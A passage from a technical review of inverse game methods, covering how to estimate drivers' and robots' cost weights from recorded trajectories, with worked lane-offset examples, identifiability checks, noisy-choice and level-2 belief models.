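|---|---|---|---|---|
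| 3 | 8 ms | 81 ms | 11.0 | 60 ms |
| 5 | 15 ms | 290 ms | 19.2 | 280 ms |
| 7 | 31 ms | 680 ms | 22.7 | 630 ms |

Dividing the time for the differentiated fit by the number of updates gives about 7, 15 and 30 ms per update, close to the time for one game solution. Almost all the time therefore seems to be spent solving the game again after each update rather than computing the derivative. Going from three cars to seven makes each update take about four times as long and doubles the number of updates. Only the three-car version ran fast enough for planning at ten steps a second.

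The gradient can still become a bottleneck when a planner must run faster than this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aerial GRIPPER*, built a drone that catches a moving ground robot while estimating how the robot trades off reaching its goal, evading the drone and saving effort. They express the whole game in terms of the inputs, which removes the states and multipliers from the unknowns. The implicit function theorem then requires the solution $\xi$ of

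$$H\xi=r,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the target's cost with respect to its own inputs, and $r$ is the gradient of the mismatch with respect to those inputs. Chen and colleagues neither build nor invert $H$. They repeat the update

$$\xi\leftarrow\xi-\alpha(H\xi-r),$$

which needs only the product $H\xi$. For a small number $\epsilon$, this product is approximately the change in the cost gradient when the inputs move by $\epsilon\xi$, divided by $\epsilon$, so it takes about as much work as two gradients. With a suitable step size $\alpha$, the iteration converges if $H$ is positive definite, as it normally is when the target's plan is a strict minimum.

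With a horizon of 20 steps, the method took 19.67 ms per planning step on a laptop processor. A version that inverted $H$ took 28.55 ms, and one that used KKT constraints took 78.71 ms. The saving over explicit inversion is useful but modest. $H$ is only a 60-by-60 matrix here, which a laptop can invert in well under a millisecond, so most of the saving probably comes from not building it. The advantage should grow with longer horizons and more inputs.

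Despite this poor result, KKT constraints were slightly faster than differentiation in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Which approach is faster depends on the game, the software and how early each method stops. KKT constraints also gave the best trajectory predictions in the drone test, with an error of 2.93 mm against 8.07 mm, but by far the worst weights. Chen and colleagues explain that different weights can produce similar trajectories over a short horizon.

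Their gradient formula also omits the drone's equilibrium response to a change in the target's plan, because it differentiates the target's own equilibrium condition while holding the drone's inputs fixed. In the one-step lane-offset game from 3, with both weights at 1, the same shortcut gives a derivative of $-1/2$ for the driver's input with respect to the driver's weight. The correct value is $-2/3$, because the assistant does less when the driver does more. An error in the gradient doesn't matter at a perfect fit, where the mismatch is zero. When the model can't match the data exactly, descent with this gradient may settle on different weights from those that minimise the mismatch.

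A longer horizon also takes more computation, though the reported times grow unevenly. The drone planner took 13.78 ms with 10 steps, 14.26 ms with 15, 19.67 ms with 20 and 35.84 ms with 25. In principle, the work per iteration grows roughly in proportion to the horizon if the solver exploits the link between neighbouring steps, and with the cube of the horizon if it treats the whole problem as a dense matrix. The number of iterations can also change, so these four timings don't establish a general rule.

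Zhou, Jin and Wang's *D3G* distributes the computation across the robots. Each robot handles its own part of the differentiated KKT system and exchanges intermediate results with its neighbours until the parts agree. It then updates its own cost parameters using only the error in its own trajectory. Zhou and colleagues say that the computation for centralised methods grows exponentially with the number of robots and the horizon. The timings from the ramp merge grow more slowly than that, although seven cars is still a small number. In Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, the distributed method was faster than two centralised ones as the number of robots increased, even though it needed more rounds of communication.

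This approach suits a team of robots with one owner. In traffic, other drivers don't share intermediate results, so one car would have to do all the computing. Zhou and colleagues also assume that each robot's cost is strictly convex in its own trajectory. This doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium in general, although they take it to. If each of two robots simply minimises its squared distance to the other, both costs are strictly convex in this sense, but any position the robots share is an equilibrium.

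## Checking which cost weights the data can determine

The drone test showed that a close fit doesn't prove the fitted weights are the true ones. Recording more data can resolve some ambiguities, but no amount of data will resolve the others.

### The scale of each agent's cost

The data can determine only the ratios between an agent's weights, so the analyst fixes one of them. This doesn't put different agents' weights on a common scale. If the lane-offset game gives $q_1=1.5$ and $q_2=0.5$, the driver accepts more steering effort than the assistant to remove the same offset. But the offset doesn't necessarily bother the driver three times as much, because the driver may mind steering less.

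### Different weights with the same trajectory

In open-loop play of the two-step game, agent $i$ steers $-q_i(x_1+x_2)$ and then $-q_ix_2$. Adding up both agents' inputs leaves only the sum of the weights, $S=q_1+q_2$:

$$x_2=\frac{x_0}{1+3S+S^2},\qquad x_1=(1+S)\,x_2.$$

From an offset of 11, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$ therefore both give offsets of 3 and 1, but the inputs differ. With equal weights, each agent steers $-4$ and then $-1$. With unequal weights, the driver steers $-6$ and then $-1.5$, and the assistant steers $-2$ and then $-0.5$. Any recording of the inputs is therefore enough to tell the two pairs of weights apart, while camera footage showing only the car's position is not.

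In feedback play the offsets contain more information, because each agent allows for the other's later response:

$$x_1=\frac{x_0}{1+S+\dfrac{S+q_1^2+q_2^2}{(1+S)^2}},\qquad x_2=\frac{x_1}{1+S}.$$

The second step gives the sum $S$, and the first step then gives $q_1^2+q_2^2$. Together they determine the two weights except for their order. With weights of $(1.5,0.5)$ and a starting offset of 42, the next offsets are 12 and 4. The driver steers $-23$ and $-6$, and the assistant $-7$ and $-2$. With weights of $(0.5,1.5)$, the two agents swap inputs and the car follows the same path. No other weights fit exactly, so the two solutions are isolated, and a descent method may find either one depending on where it starts.

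Li and colleagues proved that this can happen even in linear-quadratic games with noise-free observations. In some feedback games, several isolated costs match the observed states from every initial state (their Proposition 1). Their example uses the dynamics of the lane-offset game but fixes the second agent's weight on effort at 2. The true weights on the offset are $(1,1)$, but $(1/2,2)$ gives the same states. Dividing the second agent's cost by 2 makes the weights relative to effort $(1,1/2)$ and $(1/2,1)$, so the states match because the agents have again swapped weights. From an offset of 147, both pairs lead to offsets of 50 and then 20. The first agent steers $-66$ and then $-20$ under the true weights, and $-31$ and then $-10$ under the others.

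Li and colleagues conclude that normalising the weights doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since these cost vectors are not multiples of each other. They also note that not every linear-quadratic game has this problem. The result concerns only states. The agents' strategies differ between the two solutions, so recorded inputs would tell them apart.

Complete recordings can be ambiguous too if they all start in the same place. Suppose the driver in the one-step game may prefer some offset $d$ other than the centre, and minimises $q_1(x_1-d)^2+u_1^2$. The car starts at 3, each agent steers $-1$, and the car ends at 1. The driver's condition is $q_1(1-d)=1$, which holds for both $q_1=1$, $d=0$ and $q_1=2$, $d=1/2$. A second recording from 6, in which each agent steers $-2$ and the car ends at 2, adds the condition $q_1(2-d)=2$. Only $q_1=1$ and $d=0$ satisfy both conditions.

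### Different weights with the same strategy

More starting states can't help when two costs lead to the same rule in every state. To see this in the two-step game, give the driver a more flexible cost:

$$J_1=a\,x_1^2+b\,x_2^2+e\,(u_{1,0}^2+u_{1,1}^2)+r\,(u_{2,0}^2+u_{2,1}^2).$$

The last term means that the driver may also mind the assistant's effort. Take the earlier feedback recording, with offsets of 31, 9 and 3, in which each agent steers $-11$ and then $-3$. At the second step both agents follow the rule of steering $-x_1/3$, so the driver's two equilibrium conditions are

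$$3b-3e=0,\qquad 9a+b-10e+r=0.$$

Fixing $e=1$ gives $b=1$ and $9a+r=9$. The original cost, with $a=1$ and $r=0$, satisfies these equations, and so does a cost with $a=0$ and $r=9$. Under the second cost, the driver doesn't care about the offset after the first step but minds the assistant's effort nine times as much as their own, so they steer early to save the assistant work later. Both costs produce the same rules, so the driver behaves identically with this assistant from every starting offset. Even if the analyst requires non-negative weights, the data only narrow $a$ to between 0 and 1 and $r$ to between 0 and 9.

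Under open-loop play, the data contain no information about $r$. The driver takes the assistant's inputs as fixed, so a penalty on them can't affect the driver's choice.

### Conditions for unique weights

For open-loop games, Molloy and colleagues give conditions under which the residual fit has a unique answer. In the version that solves the multiplier equations exactly, the sum of squared violations for agent $i$ is

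$$\theta_i^\top W_i\,\theta_i,$$

where the recording determines the matrix $W_i$. Fix the first weight at 1 and delete the first row and column of $W_i$. If the remaining matrix has full rank, the fitted weights are unique. They are also the true weights up to scale, provided that the recording is an exact open-loop equilibrium of the assumed game, the true first weight is positive, and the fit uses only instants when the inputs are away from their limits.

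Molloy and colleagues compare this condition with persistence of excitation, the requirement in adaptive control that signals vary enough to reveal the unknown parameters. The condition can fail if the recording is too short, uses too few time points, or shows a system at rest. For example, a car that starts in the centre of the lane and stays there is consistent with any values of $q_1$ and $q_2$.

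The two-bird game needed three instants because each bird has six unknown weights. Each bird also has three inputs, so each instant gives three equations per bird. The final instant adds no useful equations, because an open-loop agent makes no effort when there is no future left to affect. Three instants therefore give exactly six useful equations per bird.

Even when the matrix has full rank, noisy data can make the estimated weights unreliable. Molloy and colleagues also give a one-agent example in which the state $x$ starts at 1 and changes at rate $u$ for three seconds. The cost has weights of 1 on $u^2$, 5 on $x^2$ and 2 on the product $xu$. Their method recovers all the weights from clean data, but one eigenvalue of the matrix is more than 15,000 times the other. The integral of $xu$ depends only on the first and last states, so this feature acts as a penalty on the final state, which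 is almost zero. The recording therefore contains hardly any information about the weight on $xu$, and a small measurement error could change its estimate greatly.

For linear-quadratic feedback games with no end time, Inga and colleagues describe every cost that is consistent with a given set of rules. They rewrite the Riccati equations as

$$M_i\,\theta_i=0,$$

where the dynamics and all agents' rules determine $M_i$. The possible weights for agent $i$ are the vectors in the null space of $M_i$ that also put a positive cost on the agent's own inputs. With $n$ states and $p_i$ inputs, there are $np_i$ equations. If the cost matrices may be any symmetric matrices, there are always more unknowns than equations, and infinitely many costs fit even after the analyst fixes the scale.

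Restricting the cost matrices to diagonal form can make the weights unique up to scale. In a two-player example with two states, each player has three weights and two equations, so only the scale is undetermined. In a three-player example with four states, two inputs per player and diagonal matrices, the null space has two dimensions, so one trade-off between weights is undetermined as well as the scale. When the researchers estimated the rules from noisy trajectories, the null space shifted at every noise level they tried. The fitted costs still reproduced the behaviour well at low noise, but the true weights were no longer among the exact solutions.

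Two papers from 2026 extend these solution sets. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, cover systems in which algebraic equations tie some variables together at every instant. For example, if two robots hold a rigid bar, the position of one end restricts the position of the other. The solution set is convex, but it can be larger than in an ordinary game because the system has fewer independent states, and so fewer equilibrium conditions, while the cost can still weight every variable. Kumar and Reddy also warn that a modeler who leaves out the algebraic equations may mistake the effect of a physical link for the agents' preferences.

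*Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear–Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) treats disturbances that grow with the state or the inputs, as human movement errors can. Unlike additive noise, these disturbances change the equilibrium conditions, but the conditions remain linear in each player's weights. To recover the rules, the method requires the recorded states to vary in every direction. This excitation condition doesn't make the weights unique. In the one-state example of the driver who may mind the assistant's effort, one non-zero offset reveals a linear rule, but a change in $a$ can still compensate for a change in $r$.

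In all three papers, the analyst can combine any acceptable cost for one agent with any acceptable cost for another, but only if the analyst knows every agent's rule. If the analyst sees only the offsets in the lane game, the agents' weights can't be chosen independently, because a higher $q_1$ requires a lower $q_2$.

Shared constraints add another ambiguity, because a car may turn sharply to follow its preferred path or to avoid a collision. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (September 2026) describes the costs behind a generalized Nash equilibrium when the constraints are linear in the expected states and all agents have the same multipliers. The null space gives the quadratic weights and a combined linear term, the sum of the agent's own linear cost and the constraint's multiplier. A second problem then separates that cost from the multiplier, but its solution may not be unique,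 and the researchers leave the conditions for uniqueness open. For nonlinear feedback games, Li and colleagues leave the conditions for exact recovery to future work.

### What happens when the game changes

Cost weights that the data leave undetermined are harmless as long as the analyst only predicts the same agents in the same game. If the agents or the game change, weights that fit the data equally well can give different predictions.

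The open-loop weights $(1,1)$ and $(1.5,0.5)$ both predict offsets of 3 and 1 from a start of 11, but their predictions differ if the driver is limited to 4 units of steering per step. With equal weights, the driver never steers more than that anyway, so the prediction stays the same. With unequal weights, the driver would steer $-6$ without the limit. The assistant makes up only part of the difference, and the offsets become 4.2 and 1.4.

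Recordings of the driver with this assistant cannot distinguish the two feedback costs for the driver, but the costs lead to different steering when the assistant is switched off. From an offset of 15, the driver who cares about both offsets steers $-9$ and then $-3$, which takes the car to 6 and then 3. The driver who acted early only to spare the assistant no longer has a reason to do so, and steers $-5$ twice, which takes the car to 10 and then 5.

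The two costs' predictions differ less when the change to the assistant is smaller. Suppose the assistant's steering keeps its cost but loses some of its effect on the car. At 95% of the original effect, the two costs predict offsets after the first step that differ by 0.05. The difference is 0.11 at 90% and 0.29 at 80%, compared with 4 when the assistant has no effect.

*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* proves a general result of this kind for games without constraints. Suppose each matrix in the new dynamics differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$, and the inferred weights are within $\epsilon$ of some weights that explain the original behaviour exactly. Under the new dynamics, let the agents play the equilibrium for the inferred weights instead of the one for the true weights. Each agent's true cost then changes by at most an amount of order

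$$\epsilon\,T^6\,(N\xi^2)^{O(T^2)},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the horizon and $\xi>1$ bounds the sizes of the dynamics, costs, rules and disturbances. The inferred weights need not be close to the true ones. They only have to be close to weights that produce the same strategies.

The bound is linear in $\epsilon$, but its constant is far too large for the bound to serve as a safety margin. With three agents, 20 steps and $\xi=2$, the factor $(N\xi^2)^{T^2}$ alone is about $10^{431}$. The theorem also assumes the same agents and small errors in their weights, so it doesn't cover a partner with quite different preferences. It doesn't cover new constraints either, because the researchers could not bound how the multipliers would change.

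The researchers tested transfer in a simulation of three vehicles at a junction without signals, and added errors to both the weights and the dynamics. Over 30 random trials at each error level, the median change in total cost grew roughly in proportion to the error up to 0.075, and faster after that. At an error of 0.1, the vehicles no longer followed the original crossing paths.

They then ran three small wheeled robots on different surfaces, using weights inferred for the laboratory floor:

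| Surface | Change in dynamics | Average change in total cost | Increase over laboratory floor, per unit of change in dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory floor | 0 | 0.77 | none |
| Paper | 0.195 | 2.46 | 8.7 |
| Fabric | 0.618 | 6.13 | 8.7 |
| Wet floor | 2.81 | 42.25 | 14.8 |

The last column is the same for paper and fabric, which fits a linear relationship well, though these are only two surfaces. The wet floor is less informative because the wheels slipped and the robots didn't move, which would probably have happened with the true weights too. The planner used the measured wheel response for each surface, so the experiment supports reusing costs when the new dynamics are known. The researchers inferred the weights from a computed equilibrium rather than from recorded driving. A separate test on 100 random games with collision constraints checked only that the inferred costs reproduced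 the original behaviour.

### A procedure for checking the weights

If the recording includes the inputs, the analyst should start with the null space of the residual matrix. For the driver's four weights in the feedback recording, this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&3&-3&0\\9&1&-10&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with columns for $a$, $b$, $e$ and $r$. Its null space contains $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,9)$. One dimension is the scale. The difference between the two vectors, $(-1,0,0,9)$, is a real ambiguity, and it identifies which weights trade off and at what rate.

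With noisy data, no direction gives exactly zero, so the analyst looks for small singular values. Singular values depend on the features' units, so the features should be put on comparable scales before the calculation. If the matrix also has columns for the multipliers, the analyst should check whether a null direction involves the weights. In one of the methods that Molloy and colleagues tested on the bird game, the matrix for each bird had rank 12 instead of 18, but the weights were still unique because only the multipliers were ambiguous.

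When the inputs are missing, the analyst can check for ambiguity using the derivatives of the predicted observations with respect to the weights. This test is only local. At weights of $(1,1)$ in the feedback game, raising one weight and lowering the other has no first-order effect on the offsets, so the test shows an ambiguity even though no other pair fits exactly. At $(1.5,0.5)$ it shows none, even though swapping the two agents' weights gives another exact fit.

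For a more complete picture, the analyst can profile a weight by fixing it at a series of values, refitting all the others at each value, and plotting the best mismatch. Every refit requires solving the game again, because holding the other weights fixed would hide any trade-off between the weights. The table below shows the profile of the driver's weight for the feedback recording that starts at 42 and has offsets of 12 and 4. The last column is the sum of squared errors divided by the noise variance, for a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

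| Driver's weight (fixed) | Best assistant's weight | Predicted offsets | Scaled mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 11.90, 4.14 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 12, 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 12.03, 3.95 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 12, 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 11.45, 3.82 | 33 |

The profile has two exact minima, as the algebra predicted, but the ridge between them is very low. By the usual approximation for Gaussian noise, a 95% interval includes every value whose mismatch is within about 3.8 of the minimum. Here the interval runs from 0 to almost 1.9. A measurement error of 0.1 on a starting offset of 42 is enough that we can't tell whether the driver cares about the lane at all. Ruling out a driver's weight of 1 would take about a dozen recordings like this one, and no number of them would show which agent has the larger weight.

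A flat profile means the weight is undetermined, and a profile that is flat on one side gives only a bound on the weight. If there are separate minima, each refit needs several starting points, because a search that starts from the neighbouring solution can follow one minimum and miss the other. Profiling a large game takes a lot of computation. Ten values for each of ten weights require 100 fits, and each fit solves the game many times. A posterior distribution over all the weights gives similar information in a form a planner can use.

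The next step is to collect data that resolve the particular ambiguity. Varied initial states help when the ambiguity comes from having only one trajectory, as with the driver's preferred offset. They don't help with $a$ and $r$, because every starting offset gives the same two equations multiplied by a constant. A single recording with the assistant switched off would resolve that ambiguity. If the agents' weights are interchangeable, the analyst needs at least one agent's inputs, which traffic recordings rarely include when several agents act on one vehicle.

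The analyst has to fix or regularise whatever the data leave undetermined. Setting $r=0$ means assuming that the driver doesn't mind the assistant's effort, which is reasonable if the assistant is a machine but less so if it is a human partner. In the example from Li and colleagues, a small penalty on large weights favours $(1,1)$ over $(1/2,2)$, regardless of which pair is true. The penalty doesn't distinguish $(1.5,0.5)$ from $(0.5,1.5)$, because both vectors have the same length.

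Before relying on a cost chosen this way, the analyst should solve the new game with several of the costs that fit equally well. If they all predict nearly the same behaviour, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that use. If one predicts an offset of 6 and another predicts 10, the analyst should report the range or collect the missing recording.

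## Allowing for people who do not play an equilibrium

Even when the data determine a single set of weights, those weights can be wrong because the people recorded may not have been playing the assumed equilibrium, or any equilibrium.

### Drivers in a merging simulator

Traffic recordings are poor evidence on this question because they don't show what drivers do with the pedals, and researchers can't choose how an encounter starts. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) avoided both problems in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator* by having two people each drive a simulated car towards a merge, on a simplified road seen from above. The cars' positions and speeds could explain which driver went first and how long the conflict lasted. But the drivers held their acceleration constant and changed it at a few decision moments, whereas continuous optimisation would require them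 to keep adjusting it. The researchers conclude that drivers do not continuously optimise their expected utility, and they recommend models with intermittent, piecewise-constant inputs.

This matters for fitting even if drivers choose each held input well. In the two-step lane-offset game, suppose the driver has to hold one input for both steps, while the assistant can change its input. Both weights are 1 and play is open-loop. From an offset of 17, the driver steers $-4$ twice, the assistant steers $-7$ and then $-1$, and the offsets are 6 and 1. The usual conditions give the driver a weight of $4/7$ from the first step and 4 from the second. The driver made only one decision, so the analyst should add the two conditions together:

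$$(u_{1,0}+u_{1,1})+q_1(x_1+2x_2)=-8+8q_1=0.$$

This gives the correct weight, $q_1=1$. With a real recording, the analyst would first have to find the decision moments.

The methods below relax other parts of the equilibrium assumption, and none of them models held inputs.

### Noisy choice

The most common relaxation assumes that people usually choose low-cost actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Suppose agent $i$ chooses a probability density $\pi$ over its inputs instead of a single input. Let $Q_i(x,u_i)$ be its expected cost-to-go if it plays $u_i$ in state $x$. The agent minimises

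$$\mathbb E_\pi[Q_i(x,u_i)]-\tau H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\mathbb E_\pi[\log\pi(u_i)],$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out choices, and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how much the spread counts. With $Z=\int e^{-Q_i(x,u)/\tau}\,du$, the same quantity equals

$$\tau\,\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(u_i)}{e^{-Q_i(x,u_i)/\tau}/Z}\right]-\tau\log Z.$$

The first term is $\tau$ times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when the two densities are equal. The best policy is therefore

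$$\pi_i(u_i\mid x)=\frac{e^{-Q_i(x,u_i)/\tau}}{Z},$$

and the agent's cost-to-go from $x$ is $-\tau\log Z$, which enters the same calculation one step earlier.

Mehr and colleagues define an Entropic Cost Equilibrium as a set of policies in which every agent chooses in this way at every step. Each agent's $Q_i$ averages over the other agents' random inputs, so the policies depend on one another, but the agents draw their inputs independently once they know the state. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the policies approach a feedback Nash equilibrium. As it grows, the choices become uniformly random. (The published formula for the cost-to-go lacks the minus sign, and the published definition of $Q_i$ leaves out the entropy of later choices. Neither affects the solution for linear-quadratic games.)

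In linear-quadratic games, each policy is a normal distribution whose mean is the ordinary feedback Nash rule. Suppose each agent in the one-step lane-offset game has a weight $a$ on the squared offset and $b$ on its own squared effort. The variance of its input is then

$$\frac{\tau}{2(a+b)}.$$

When the offset is 3 and all weights and the temperature equal 1, each agent steers $-1$ on average, with a standard deviation of $1/2$.

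In this model, the more an error would raise an agent's cost, the less likely the agent is to make it. That is plausible for a driver who relaxes on an empty road and concentrates next to a barrier, but less so for a driver looking at a phone, whose errors don't get smaller when the danger is greater.

Inga and colleagues had earlier applied the exponential to whole trajectories. They gave each agent its own density, proportional to $e^{-J_i}$, and chose the weights that made the recordings most likely. The normalising integral runs over all possible trajectories, so they approximated it using a quadratic version of the cost around each recording. For feedback play, they first estimated the other agents' rules and inserted them into the dynamics, which left a single-agent problem. They proved that the fitted density gives the right expected costs, but only if every agent's density reproduces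 the average features of all the agents, which is a strong assumption when interests conflict.

The method was tested on two simulated players who each apply a torque to a beam with a ball on it. The true weights on the ball's squared position were 20 and 1. In the feedback game, the estimates were 19.4 and 0.53. When the players instead minimised the sum of their costs, both estimates were 10.1, because only the sum affects the behaviour. Mehr and colleagues criticise the method for leaving the coupling between agents out of the trajectory probabilities and for needing the feedback rules in advance.

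Their own method fits the weights by matching features. For each agent in turn, it solves the noisy game for the current weights, samples trajectories from it and updates

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\big(\text{average recorded features}-\text{average predicted features}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the recorded cars stayed further apart than the predicted ones, the recorded proximity feature is smaller and its weight rises. For a single agent, this update follows the gradient of the likelihood. With several agents, that is true only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, and the researchers give no proof that the updates converge.

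In the one-step game from Section 3, with all true weights equal to 1, the squared offset averages 1.5 and each agent's squared effort averages 1.25 over a large set of recordings. If the analyst currently guesses 2 for every weight, the model predicts averages of 1.25 and 1.125. It already predicts the average inputs correctly, but the recorded inputs vary more than predicted, so the update lowers all the weights.

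In this example, scale and rationality are confounded because the policy depends only on $Q_i/\tau$. Multiplying an agent's weights and temperature by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. Weights of 1 with a temperature of 1 and weights of 4 with a temperature of 4 both give a standard deviation of $1/2$. Mehr and colleagues set every temperature to 1, which fixes the scale and rules out the zero cost. A steadier driver, with a standard deviation of $1/4$, then gets weights of 4. The analyst might conclude that this driver cares four times as much about both the lane and the effort, when the driver may only be paying more attention. Differences between drivers cause a similar problem if the analyst fits one set of weights to all of them, because the model can only treat those differences as noise.

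### The noisy game on recorded merges

Mehr and colleagues tested their method on the 87 ramp merges mentioned earlier, from the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic. Each merge has three cars. The merging car and the car behind it play the game, while the car ahead is a moving obstacle. The researchers left out merges shorter than 5 or longer than 9 seconds, and the rest took 6.3 seconds on average.

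They used two baselines. One was continuous inverse optimal control, the method behind the separate fits in their simulation. The other was the intelligent driver model, a car-following formula designed by experts, with parameters fitted to the same merges. For each merge, the researchers simulated the learned policies ten times and measured position errors over 5 seconds. The game had much smaller errors than the separate fits, and about the same errors as the car-following formula. They also compared averages over the whole set:

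| Average | Recorded | Noisy game | Car-following formula | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Following car's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Distance from merging car to car ahead (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Distance from merging car to car behind (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

Of the three models, the game has the smallest errors for both speeds and the largest for both distances. Its largest error, about 1.3 m, is in the distance between the two cars that play the game. The researchers attribute the larger distance errors of all three models to greater uncertainty in distances.

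These results support modelling the interaction, but they don't show that the noise model is right, because the separate fits also assume noisy choice and there is no comparison with an exact Nash equilibrium. The data come from a single ramp where traffic was moving at only about 12 km/h, and the researchers seem to have fitted and tested on the same merges.

### Approximate best responses

The analyst can instead avoid modelling how people make errors, and measure how much the errors cost them. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, add up what each agent could have saved by changing only its own actions. Writing $\hat u$ for the recorded inputs, the loss for one recording is

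$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i\Big[J_i(\hat u_i,\hat u_{-i};\theta_i)-\min_{u_i}J_i(u_i,\hat u_{-i};\theta_i)\Big].$$

It is zero only if the recording is a Nash equilibrium for those weights.

In the open-loop lane-offset game from 11, each agent should steer $-4$ and then $-1$. Suppose the driver steers $-3$ at the first step and everyone otherwise keeps to the plan. The offsets are then 4 and 2. At the true weights, the driver's cost is 30, and steering $-4$ would have reduced it to 27. The assistant's cost is 37, and steering $-4.6$ and then $-1.2$ would have reduced it to 35.6. The loss is the sum of these two reductions, $3 + 1.4 = 4.4$. The assistant adds 1.4 to the loss even though it made no error, because it could have lowered its cost by that much if it had known that the driver would steer less.

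The error can't be detected from this recording alone, because the driver's inputs are exactly right for a weight of $1/2$. In a second recording, the driver errs the other way and steers $-5$, so the offsets are 2 and 0. The driver's true weight on the offset, relative to effort, is 1. Fitting both recordings together gives the following values for that weight.

| Normalisation | Least-squares KKT residual | Suboptimality loss |
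|---|---|---|
| Effort weight fixed at 1 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| The two weights sum to 1 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The suboptimality loss does better under both normalisations, but the normalisation matters as much as the choice of loss. When the effort weight is fixed, lowering the other weight shrinks both the total cost and the amount by which it could be reduced. Feik and colleagues suggest using non-negative weights that sum to 1.

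If costs are linear in the weights, the loss is convex in them, because the saving from each alternative plan is linear in the weights and the maximum of linear functions is convex. The analyst can compute the loss and its slope without solving the game, using only each agent's best response to the recorded actions of the others. The slope is the difference between the features of the recording and those of the best responses. The loss also rules out weights that make the recording locally the worst plan. The earlier overshoot fitted a weight of $-2$ with no KKT residual, but under that weight the agents could have saved an unlimited amount.

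The main guarantee relates the loss to prediction error:

$$\Big(\mu-\frac L2\Big)\,d^2\;\le\;\ell\;\le\;\ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the recorded actions to the nearest equilibrium for the fitted weights, and $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ is a loss based on first-order conditions. The constant $L$ bounds how fast an agent's cost gradient changes with its own action. The constant $\mu$ is positive when the agents' gradients together satisfy strong monotonicity, a condition that makes the equilibrium unique. The guarantee covers games in which each agent's cost is convex in its own actions and its set of permitted actions is convex and doesn't depend on the other agents' actions. Collision constraints make one agent's permitted actions depend on another's, and the usual proximity costs aren't convex.

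The lower bound can be uninformative even for a simple convex game. In the one-step lane-offset game with a common weight $q$, $\mu=2$ and $L=2+2q$, so the constant in the bound is $1-q$, which is zero at the true weight of 1. Feik and colleagues' sharper constant for quadratic games has the same value here. The loss still detects errors in this game, so the problem is with the bound.

Their experiments use simulated markets in which 20 firms choose how much to sell in up to seven markets, and the price falls as supply rises. They generated 50 random games and added noise to the equilibrium actions. With almost no noise, their suboptimality loss and the first-order loss gave equally good predictions of new equilibria. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the actions, the first-order method's prediction error rose sharply, and with high noise, more training data increased the error.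 With the suboptimality loss, predictions worsened gradually as noise increased and improved with more data. According to the researchers, the first-order method does worse because a fit can make first-order violations small by flattening the costs. These games have no dynamics, and the errors were random noise rather than human mistakes, so the method still needs to be tested on driving.

### Mistaken beliefs about others

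A person can choose perfectly and still not play an equilibrium if they are wrong about what the others want. Ordinary inverse games, which Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) call level-1, assume that all agents know one another's costs. In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, they instead give each agent its own weights and its own beliefs about everyone else's. Each agent solves the game it believes it is in and carries out its part of the solution, so the recorded inputs of different agents come from different imagined games.

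In the one-step lane-offset game starting from 12, both true weights equal 1, but the driver wrongly believes that the assistant's weight is 2. The driver therefore steers $-3$, expecting the assistant to steer $-6$ and the car to end at 3. The assistant correctly believes that both weights are 1 and steers $-4$, expecting the same from the driver. The car ends at 5. A level-1 fit reproduces this outcome with zero error by giving the driver a weight of $3/5$ and the assistant $4/5$. Both weights are too low, although only the driver was wrong about the other's weight.

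In the level-2 model, the driver's input satisfies

$$-3=-\frac{12\,q_1}{1+q_1+\hat q_2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat q_2=3q_1-1,$$

where $\hat q_2$ is the driver's belief about the assistant's weight. The true pair, $q_1=1$ and $\hat q_2=2$, satisfies this. So does a driver with a weight of $2/3$ who correctly believes that the assistant's weight is 1. As before, other starting offsets don't help. A second committed step would help: in the two-step open-loop game, the driver's first input is $2+q_1+\hat q_2$ times the second, which gives a separate equation for the sum.

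Khan and colleagues fit the weights and beliefs by differentiating each imagined game. They use a two-step numerical example to prove that the fitting problem is not convex, even for linear-quadratic games. Two sets of parameters give losses of 0.0612 and 0.6025, and the midpoint between the sets gives a loss of 0.4041, which is above the average of the two losses, 0.33. The sets differ only in the first agent's own cost, and all beliefs have their true values, so the beliefs don't cause the non-convexity here. Matching trajectories is generally non-convex, as the earlier examples showed.

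They also bound the error from ignoring mistaken beliefs in linear-quadratic games. Write $M(\theta)$ for the matrix of the stacked KKT conditions. If $M_i$ is this matrix for the game agent $i$ believes in, $M$ is the one for the true costs, and $z_i$ is the solution of agent $i$'s imagined game, then the best level-1 loss is at most

$$\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}(M_i-M)}{\sigma_{\min}(M)}\,\|z_i\|\right)^2,$$

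where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values. Small mistakes in beliefs therefore cause small prediction errors, unless the true game is close to having no unique solution. A second bound is meant to show that differing beliefs force some error on any level-1 fit. That can't be true in general, since the level-1 fit in the lane example is exact. The exact fit is still no comfort to the analyst, because the weights are wrong and would give wrong predictions with a different partner.

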